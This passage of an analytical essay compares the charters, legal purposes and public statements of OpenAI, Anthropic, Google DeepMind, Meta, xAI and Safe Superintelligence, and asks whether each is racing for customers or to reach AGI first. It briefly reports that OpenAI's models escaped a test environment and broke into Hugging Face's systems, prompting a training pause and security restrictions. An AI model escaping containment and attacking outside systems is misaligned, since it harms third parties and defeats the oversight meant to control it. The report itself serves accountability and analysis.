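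The announcement was not binding, but OpenAI's nonprofit status was. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". The coalition points out that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, doing so is not its legal purpose. Delaware's attorney general can act for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

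OpenAI also had to describe its mission in its annual tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording from 2016 to 2024. The first version largely repeated the 2015 announcement and added that OpenAI wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI cut the line about openness in 2018. In 2021 it changed its stated goal from advancing digital intelligence to building general-purpose AI, and from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. In 2022 it added that this AI should "safely" benefit humanity. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI removed nearly all of this and kept one sentence, which gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

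Critics have focused on the missing "safely". The deletion looks bad, but it changed less than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every previous filing, but in Willison's comparison it first appears in 2022 (earlier versions did mention "safe AI technology"). The short sentence is also almost identical to the mission line in the 2018 Charter. And in October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice still described OpenAI's mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

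Another deletion matters more for judging which prize OpenAI wants. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", four years after OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary and begun taking money from investors, whose returns it capped. OpenAI released the filing without that phrase in November 2025, just after the restructuring had given investors ordinary shares. Removing the phrase made the filing more accurate, so the removal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motive than the decision to take investors' money.

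The 2021 change may be the more interesting one, because a company could ensure that AGI benefits everyone by helping someone else build it, but has to keep competing if its mission is to build AGI. For three years OpenAI gave the tax authorities the mission of building AGI and kept the mission of ensuring that it benefits everyone on its website. Willison notes that the authorities can use the statement they receive to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

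### The Charter and the stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with no commercial products. In it, OpenAI said it would try to build AGI directly but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety. So it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

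OpenAI also said, under the heading of technical leadership, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. Together, these two passages commit OpenAI to staying at the front until a trustworthy rival gets close to AGI.

The claim about the cutting edge is poor evidence of motive, since a company that wanted customers would also need to be there. The stop-and-assist clause is more informative, because neither a company determined to be first nor one that mainly wanted market share has an obvious reason to promise to stop competing. The clause fits best with founders who feared that a careless developer would win. But OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it had no customers to abandon, and the promise probably helped it recruit researchers who cared about safety. The clause is therefore decent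 evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted then, but much weaker evidence of what the company wants now.

By March 2026, critics were arguing that the clause's condition already held, so OpenAI should be helping a rival. They have a good case on timing. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI, at least internally, before 2027. If that forecast is reasonable for OpenAI, a lab of similar strength, such as Anthropic, probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

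But the clause applies only if the rival gets close "before we do", and the two-year trigger doesn't clarify that phrase. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI and two rivals are level, and each independently has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals pass the two-year test, yet each has only about a one-in-three chance of getting there first in that time. If passing the test were enough, and all three labs had made the same promise, each would have to stop and assist the other two, which makes no sense. A more natural reading is that OpenAI must also be behind. On that reading, the clause has no effect in a close race, which is the situation where OpenAI was most worried about safety.

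The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's leaders may sincerely disagree, and the Charter doesn't give anyone else the right to decide. Anthropic would also have to accept the help. The March argument therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

OpenAI should by now be able to explain how it would apply the clause. If its leaders believe AGI is months away, they should have some idea of which projects they would trust and how they would judge that one was ahead. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it regards the obligation. A company could have good reasons to keep such plans private, such as to avoid giving a rival leverage. Still, a company that doesn't expect to use the clause is more likely to stay silent.

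### What the 2025 restructuring made binding

The Charter gained some legal backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for letting OpenAI restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's conditions also include the company's use of those principles.

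Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a real gain, because OpenAI's original plan had not mentioned the Charter. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition adds that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

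If OpenAI refused to assist a rival that clearly qualified, California could take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state would have to argue that a company that publishes the principles it "will use" has promised to follow every one of them. OpenAI could reply that it agreed only to work out the specifics case by case. Both arguments are plausible, but I expect OpenAI's would be easier to win.

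The company's purpose has firmer legal protection. It must be identical to the nonprofit's, the company can't change it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before approving a change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices, expansion or lobbying, they may weigh the mission against profit. Before the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, the mission came ahead of profit on all matters. None of these rules requires or forbids trying to be first, since a board could claim to serve humanity by racing ahead, by selling ChatGPT to everyone or by stepping aside.

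The nonprofit enforces the purpose mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the company sometimes accepts delays for the sake of the purpose, although the public doesn't know how long the delays were or what caused them.

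In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may be considered on safety matters. The coalition doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is also very critical of the company.

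There are reasons to doubt that the nonprofit will be a strict enforcer. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board; the exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which Not For Private Gain says may give it a reason to favour speed. Other shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

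### Whether the 2026 principles replaced the Charter

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document is more than twice as long as the Charter but contains the term AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. This count slightly exaggerates the change, because the new document also contains "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" once each and retains the mission line.

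The larger difference between the two documents is their subject. The Charter is mostly about how to build AGI safely and what to do if someone else is about to build it. Altman wrote mostly about getting AI to people, through products that do increasingly valuable tasks, more data centres and cheaper computing, all of which would also help OpenAI win customers. He attributed the company's habit of buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small to a belief in universal prosperity, but a company in either race might buy just as much.

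Altman rejected one possible prize for developing superintelligence first, a future in which a few companies control it and hold the power that comes with it. But a company that hoped to be one of them would be unlikely to announce it, so his denial is weak evidence about OpenAI's aims.

The stop-and-assist clause is still OpenAI's policy unless OpenAI says otherwise. Some reporters concluded that OpenAI had dropped it. Writing for Euronews, Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, inferred that OpenAI would no longer step aside from the clause's absence in the new document. But Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it. The clause was still on the Charter page in June, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. OpenAI's agreement with California obliges it to publish the Charter and can end only if both sides consent in writing.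 Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change.

In practice, though, OpenAI has begun to present the five newer principles as its guide to building AI, as it did for policymakers in its public policy agenda of June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Their closest equivalent to the old clause is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could mean a joint pause, which would be a significant sacrifice. But the principles don't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and they don't require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

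The omission is more informative than most of the document. OpenAI could have repeated a well-known promise in full, but it left out the one part that could make it lose the race. This makes it less likely that OpenAI would accept losing to a rival it trusted. The omission doesn't help much in determining whether OpenAI is racing to keep its customers or to reach AGI first, because a company with either goal would prefer to drop the clause.

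### Anthropic's purpose and its trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation has changed much less. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which gave the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced that phrase with humanity's long-term benefit, and the 2026 prospectus has essentially the same wording. The stated purpose refers to neither AGI nor customers, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. It commits Anthropic to developing advanced AI, whereas OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission by helping somebody else.

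In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained why it builds powerful AI. It argued mainly that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to solve them. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

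Under this argument, Anthropic has to be near the front but doesn't have to be first. Anthropic also said that it generally didn't publish its work on improving capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

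That choice is better evidence than the rest of the document, because a company chasing market share would have been less likely to make it. But Anthropic couldn't have known how popular chatbots would become, so it may not have realized how much it was giving up. It also made the choice in an earlier period. If Mowshowitz is right that recursive self-improvement is now the core of Anthropic's business plan, the company can no longer claim to be trying not to speed up progress.

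In *Core Views*, Anthropic also says that if advanced AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, it would try to gather evidence of the danger and persuade the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building such systems. This would mean giving up both prizes. But Anthropic didn't specify what evidence would convince it, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the plan.

Anthropic's legal purpose is only slightly easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance the purpose against profit. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. These shareholders will often care more about their returns than about humanity's long-term benefit. As of 2025, legal scholars could not find a case of a court holding a Delaware company liable for neglecting its public benefit.

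Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to get round this problem by changing who chooses the directors. The trust elects most of the board and can generally remove the directors it elects. Anthropic says the trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. If they thought the directors were neglecting the company's purpose for profit, they could replace most of them without going to court or proving that anyone had broken the law.

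The trustees can't make the company's decisions themselves, though, and the directors they choose must still take shareholders' interests into account. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's purpose is also so broad that trustees might struggle to show that a decision they disliked was inconsistent with it. For example, they could reasonably see a faster release schedule as contrary to the purpose or as the only way to keep a careful company at the front of the field.

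Giving a majority of the board to outsiders with no financial stake looks like a costly signal, since some investors would pay less for shares on those terms, but such control can have other uses. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Anthropic's founders might similarly value a trust that protects them from impatient investors, whatever they plan to do with the freedom. The trust is still some evidence that they aren't simply pursuing revenue, because founders who wanted only that protection could have kept all the voting power.

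### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders said their mission was to "solve intelligence", and co-founder Demis Hassabis often added that they would then use it to solve everything else. Of all the developers' mission statements, this one comes closest to making AGI itself the goal. It doesn't mention customers or being first, although there were few rivals in 2010. Google DeepMind's current mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is general enough to fit either a research lab or an office software company. Neither statement is legally binding, and Alphabet could change the wording at any time.

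DeepMind's founders tried to obtain something stronger. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine that an agreement made around the time of Google's purchase would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had later spent years asking for a separate legal structure without shareholders, like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in 2021.

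The request is better evidence of the founders' aims than their slogan, because people who mainly wanted to sell products for Google would have had little reason to spend years on it. The refusal is harder to interpret, because Google had bought DeepMind and was paying for its research, so it had good reason to keep control whether it expected AGI or only useful products. The refusal left Alphabet's board and controlling shareholders with the power to overrule DeepMind's leaders.

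Google also has AI principles, which it published in 2018 with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed that list in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained the change partly by citing a competition between countries for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. The removal shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that outsiders cannot enforce.

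Meta has no charter for its AI work. The nearest thing is the company's general mission, which has changed from making the world "more open and connected" to bringing people closer together, and then to building "the future of human connection" and the technology for it. None of these versions is about AI. Meta's older research lab, FAIR, had its own mission to advance AI through open research for everyone's benefit, but this too was only a description that Meta could change. Zuckerberg's statements about superintelligence are therefore a chief executive's announcements, and no lasting document limits what he can announce next.

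When Facebook sold shares to the public in 2012, Zuckerberg wrote to prospective investors that "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services". OpenAI would later describe revenue in the same way, as a means to AGI. Zuckerberg's statement may have been entirely sincere, but Facebook went on to earn most of its income from advertising, and the statement was a poor guide to how hard the company would pursue revenue.

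xAI's stated mission is to "understand the universe", or in its original wording to understand the universe's "true nature". Its founders could have treated AGI as the means to this, but the mission doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or anything xAI sells. It is also compatible with losing the race, since scientists at one lab can use discoveries made at another.

For a short time, xAI had a legal commitment as well as a slogan. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which must consider society and the environment as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission.

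The status would have constrained xAI very little, because outsiders generally can't sue a Nevada benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. That makes the decision to drop it more informative, since a company with even a mild wish to look committed to the public good would probably have kept it. But xAI may have had a more ordinary reason, such as a request from investors or a wish to simplify later mergers. Either way, xAI is now part of an ordinary Texas corporation that Musk controls, so no one else can hold it to its mission.

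## Announcements of superintelligence labs and research goals

Some of the companies' announcements of new labs and research goals include deadlines, which their mission statements don't. Missing a deadline can embarrass a company, so announcing a dated goal is slightly riskier than announcing a slogan. Meeting the deadline mostly shows that the company can forecast its own progress. What the company wanted the technology for, and whether it gave a reason for getting there early, are more useful evidence of its motive.

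### Meta's personal superintelligence

On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he was committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". The memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and named 11 new researchers, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI.

Zuckerberg came close to saying that Meta wanted to be first, but he explained only why it could lead, not why leading mattered. He said its business could pay for more computing power than smaller labs had, its products already reached billions of people, and its structure let it act more boldly. He was writing for employees and probably also for researchers he hoped to hire. Meta's latest models, the Llama 4 family, had disappointed, and Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. In either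 race, a lab that has fallen behind can't offer recruits the best models to work on, so it has to offer a lot of money, an ambitious goal or both.

A month later, in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg described the goal as a consumer product. He began by saying that AI systems had started to improve themselves. People usually cite self-improvement to argue that the first company to reach superintelligence would keep its lead, but he didn't draw that conclusion. He described an assistant that knows its users deeply, helps them be better friends, and sees and hears what they do through their glasses. He expected such glasses to become people's main computers, and people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". Meta sells smart glasses and runs social networks, while other companies make most productivity software.

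Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the spending. The timing may partly explain it. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* noted that the letter appeared hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, when shareholders would want to know how superintelligence fitted the company's products. In Forrester's *Meta*, also published before the call, analysts said the company had reinvented itself from social media to the metaverse and now to superintelligence. That history is a reason for caution, because Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse, yet four years later it still earned nearly all its money from advertising.

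The only date in Zuckerberg's letter was the end of the decade. He thought the years until then would probably decide whether superintelligence became "a tool for personal empowerment" or replaced large parts of society. Meta could not be held to that prediction, but Zuckerberg did give a reason for wanting to lead. He said that others in the industry wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts.

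The memo's goal of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so" is easier to check, and Meta appears to have missed it. In August 2026, Chan and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the company had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta has also changed how it releases its models, which it used to let anyone download. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might share fewer models, and an article in Jewish World Review reported that the new lab later favoured models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars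 Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy*, 2026). A company can change its release policy for many reasons, but these changes look more like a search for a way to compete than a fixed plan to reach superintelligence first.

### Why Zuckerberg thinks a lead matters

Zuckerberg finally explained the value of a lead in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on the day Muse Glimmer came out. He wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because companies copy each other's innovations within months but people always want the most advanced model, or the best one at a given price. This is a reason to race for customers. Such a lead is worth having while it lasts, and the company has to win it again with its next model. (Zuckerberg was arguing that Washington shouldn't delay American releases, but the reasoning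 applies equally to Meta and OpenAI.)

Elsewhere in the essay he described a lead that might be permanent. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he argued, any lab that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. He imagined an AI learning to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If everyone else stayed at the old efficiency, a lab with slightly over 1% of the world's computing power could match all the others combined.

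Zuckerberg's remedy was for Meta and other companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting a large majority of it to ordinary people's goals. But his own example shows that a majority may not be enough. If 2% of the computers ran the self-improving system at 100 times the efficiency of the rest, that system would have about twice the effective power of the other 98%. The remedy works only if the efficiency gains quickly reach the computers that serve the public, and Zuckerberg didn't explain what would make a lab share them.

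Zuckerberg holds the belief that makes it attractive to reach superintelligence first, but he drew from it a plan to distribute AI as widely as possible. He promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who wanted to pay for more computing power. He also said the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, which is what a company determined to get there first might do. If Meta ever gets a clear lead and keeps its best model in-house, it will be easy to hold this promise against the company. Meta gives up little by making the promise now, because it has no such lead.

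The essay also suited Meta's position in Washington. Zuckerberg had made much the same case two weeks earlier in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He asked for looser limits on training data and defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Both would help a company trying to catch up. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used Meta's, only Meta would benefit.

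Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They set no date. Investors nonetheless put in $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. By the end of 2025 the company had released nothing, and Meta had tried to buy it and then hired Gross. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because it could take a long time and partly because he saw value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. Forgoing product sales for over a year is much better evidence of wanting superintelligence than Meta's letter is. But the money the company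 raised also shows that a company can benefit financially from announcing plans for superintelligence long before it has anything to sell.

### OpenAI's move from AGI to an automated researcher

OpenAI's target changed several times in 2025. In January, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. In February, Altman (2025) called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that could handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That is an easier standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

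None of these targets had a deadline, although Altman gave dates for some of his forecasts about AI in general. He expected systems that could come up with novel insights to arrive in 2026, and they have. He was a better forecaster than many critics thought, but a company that wanted only customers could have made the same forecast.

*Reflections* contains some better evidence. Altman wrote that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need to build a product company or raise so much money. If so, they started out wanting something other than customers. Altman had an interest in saying this, though. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly argued that it needed to offer investors ordinary shares, and presenting its products as a way to pay for the mission helped that case. When he wrote about financing new data centres that September, he made a commercial argument to investors, calling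 more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

OpenAI adopted a more precise goal on October 28, 2025, when Altman announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail at this goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that when Altman was asked on a livestream that day when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that he preferred the 2028 goal to satisfying everyone with a definition. Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's new AGI.

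The announcement came on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. In the same post, Altman said the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion in computing costs over the coming years and was comfortable with this given the growth it expected in capability and revenue. Investors judging whether that was reasonable would have welcomed a schedule.

### Whether OpenAI met its first deadline

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the research-intern goal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines such an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern in nearly the same terms in March, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition at the last minute to fit the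 result.

OpenAI's research staff had come to rely on AI. By mid-August, their AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But agents can work for a long time without achieving much, so success rates are better evidence of their usefulness. OpenAI found that these rates had generally risen between January and July. Even so, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

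Whether OpenAI met the goal therefore depends on how often an intern has to succeed and how much help it may have, and OpenAI never specified either. Its claim is reasonable for a system that works "under human direction", since human interns need help too. A stricter judge could ask for the success rate on multi-day tasks, which OpenAI didn't publish. OpenAI also did all the measuring itself. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and warned that its methods were preliminary.

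The 2028 goal has become less clear. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from fully autonomous research. That was a fair reading of the sentence, but an automated AI researcher was still first on the post's list of goals. In September, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards having one by March 2028. That version would work under human supervision, so OpenAI seems to have kept the date and made the goal easier. Under the June wording, OpenAI could arguably declare success well before March 2028.

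### OpenAI's reasons for automating research

OpenAI's goal of automating its research is modest evidence that it cares about more than customers, mainly because it put this goal ahead of things customers would notice. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) said that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but wasn't giving this priority, because self-improvement and automated safety research were more urgent. He runs the research, so his account of its priorities is stronger evidence than a marketing slogan would be. Still, a company that wanted only to sell ChatGPT could also want to automate its research, because cheaper research means better products.

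Pachocki said that OpenAI focused on recursive self-improvement because it was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He gave the same reason for OpenAI's decision, around 2017, to seek far more computing power than it had planned, and added that being at the frontier would let OpenAI influence the effects of AGI. This is close to Anthropic's argument for building powerful AI. Pachocki didn't say that OpenAI had to be first, and a company in second place could accept his argument.

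He also wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other dangerous AI. Yet he thought no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the argument circular, since the proposed defence against powerful AI was more powerful AI, and somewhat at odds with the call to slow down. The two positions are compatible if labs work as fast as they safely can. However, each lab decides for itself what speed is safe, and a lab that fears its rivals' systems has a reason to set that limit high.

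OpenAI had recently shown how hard it is to judge a slowdown from outside. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks. On August 7 it imposed further security restrictions on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell 59.2%. Use by other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on OpenAI's most capable model, which is probably where caution mattered most. But researchers found other uses for nearly all the computing power, so a company can slow down one model without giving up much research.

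OpenAI's June 2026 announcement also focused much more on users than its 2025 announcements had. Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which sounds a lot like Meta's personal superintelligence, and wrote that turning AI's capabilities into useful tools was a bigger task than improving those capabilities. The Decoder linked this to OpenAI's need for revenue growth and to its new subsidiary, which sends engineers into companies to help them use AI. By then, OpenAI was presenting automated research and mass-market products as equal parts of one plan. A company could sincerely hold both goals, but the plan doesn't show which one OpenAI would put first if they conflicted.

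### xAI's forecasts

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the company announced its goal of understanding the universe, introduced a team of 12 including Musk, and invited job applications. It had no deadline or product, and the announcement was mainly useful for recruitment. That week, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that wasn't realistic, xAI would try to build it well. In March, the month he registered the company, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Either a wish to slow rivals down while he caught up or a sincere fear of what they might build would explain both signing the letter and starting xAI. Within four months of the launch, xAI had a chatbot, Grok, which it offered to paying subscribers of X.

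Musk has attached dates to his predictions more often than most of his rivals. At the launch, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In January 2026 he pushed both dates back by a year or two, saying AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity in 2030 or 2031.

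These forecasts were about AI in general and could come true even if xAI lost. Business Insider reported in December 2025 that Musk had told his staff xAI itself could achieve AGI as soon as 2026, which doesn't commit him to that year. Early dates help a company that is hiring or raising money, because someone who believes AGI is a year away has to join or invest now. But Musk has also been too optimistic about self-driving cars and trips to Mars, so he may believe his own dates. They show that he wants people to see xAI as a contender, but little about which goal he would choose.

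### Google's merger and Anthropic's call for a way to pause

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and five days before Alphabet reported its quarterly results. Hassabis told staff that AI, and ultimately AGI, could transform society, and that the merger would help Google get there faster. He also wanted the new group to work closely with Google's product teams. He gave no date for AGI and didn't say that Google had to reach it first.

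In its accounts for the same quarter, Alphabet moved DeepMind from "Other Bets", the category for ventures such as self-driving cars, to central corporate costs because DeepMind was working more closely with the rest of the company. This change is more revealing than the announcement, and it fits a company that wanted its AI researchers to help its main business. In May 2025 Hassabis said the merged lab aimed to build a "universal AI assistant" on its Gemini models. He presented it as a step towards AGI, but it is also a product Google can put on every phone that runs its software.

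Anthropic has made an unusually specific forecast, although it has no superintelligence lab. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. It was asking for tighter chip export controls and better security at AI labs, both of which sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. Anthropic set no target for itself in the forecast, and the forecast period has not ended.

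By mid-2026 Anthropic was writing about what should happen as AI took over more AI research. In early June it called for the option to pause development, according to The Decoder, and within days Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow frontier AI when necessary. Anthropic was also relying on faster research to compete, as it would soon tell prospective shareholders. These positions can be consistent, since a company might want everyone to be able to stop because it would fall behind if it stopped alone. But a pause that applied to everyone would also keep the leading companies ahead, with their existing products still on sale, so Anthropic and OpenAI could support one whatever they were racing for. A promise to pause alone would be stronger evidence that a company would give something up.

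## What leaders say in interviews, essays and memos

The companies' leaders usually tell interviewers that they compete to build something they call dangerous because somebody else will build it if they don't. Elon Musk told an audience of young founders in June 2025 that he had put off working on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. Dario Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI almost as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In a part of the essay that Quartz quoted, he called what lay ahead "a rite of passage", both turbulent and inevitable.

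A company in either race could give this answer, even one that only wanted to sell chatbots. It explains why competing might do little harm, but not what the company hopes to gain. It suggests the company is racing to get there first only if the speaker adds that it matters who does. Amodei does add this, at least about countries. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that Anthropic's commitment to racing to superintelligence should already be "priced in" to readers' views of the company.

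Musk's explanation is harder to reconcile with his earlier calls for a pause. He signed the 2023 letter when xAI had no model to pause, then built one of the world's largest computing clusters to catch up. At xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it happen. He had little to gain by saying this, so it may be closer to what he thinks than xAI's mission statement. It suggests he partly just wants to be there to see what happens, which doesn't require xAI to be first or have many customers.

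### Altman on who should control AGI

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". He also wrote that the Charter's stop-and-assist clause and a cap on investors' returns were supposed to keep OpenAI's incentives in check. The cap was meant to remove the temptation to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and its 2026 principles leave out the clause. By Altman's reasoning, the company now has more reason to take risks for profit than it did in 2023.

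Altman wrote about the race much more personally on April 10, 2026, hours after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He compared the struggle over AGI to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts people who want it. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he meant that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself, and he said this philosophy makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology widely.

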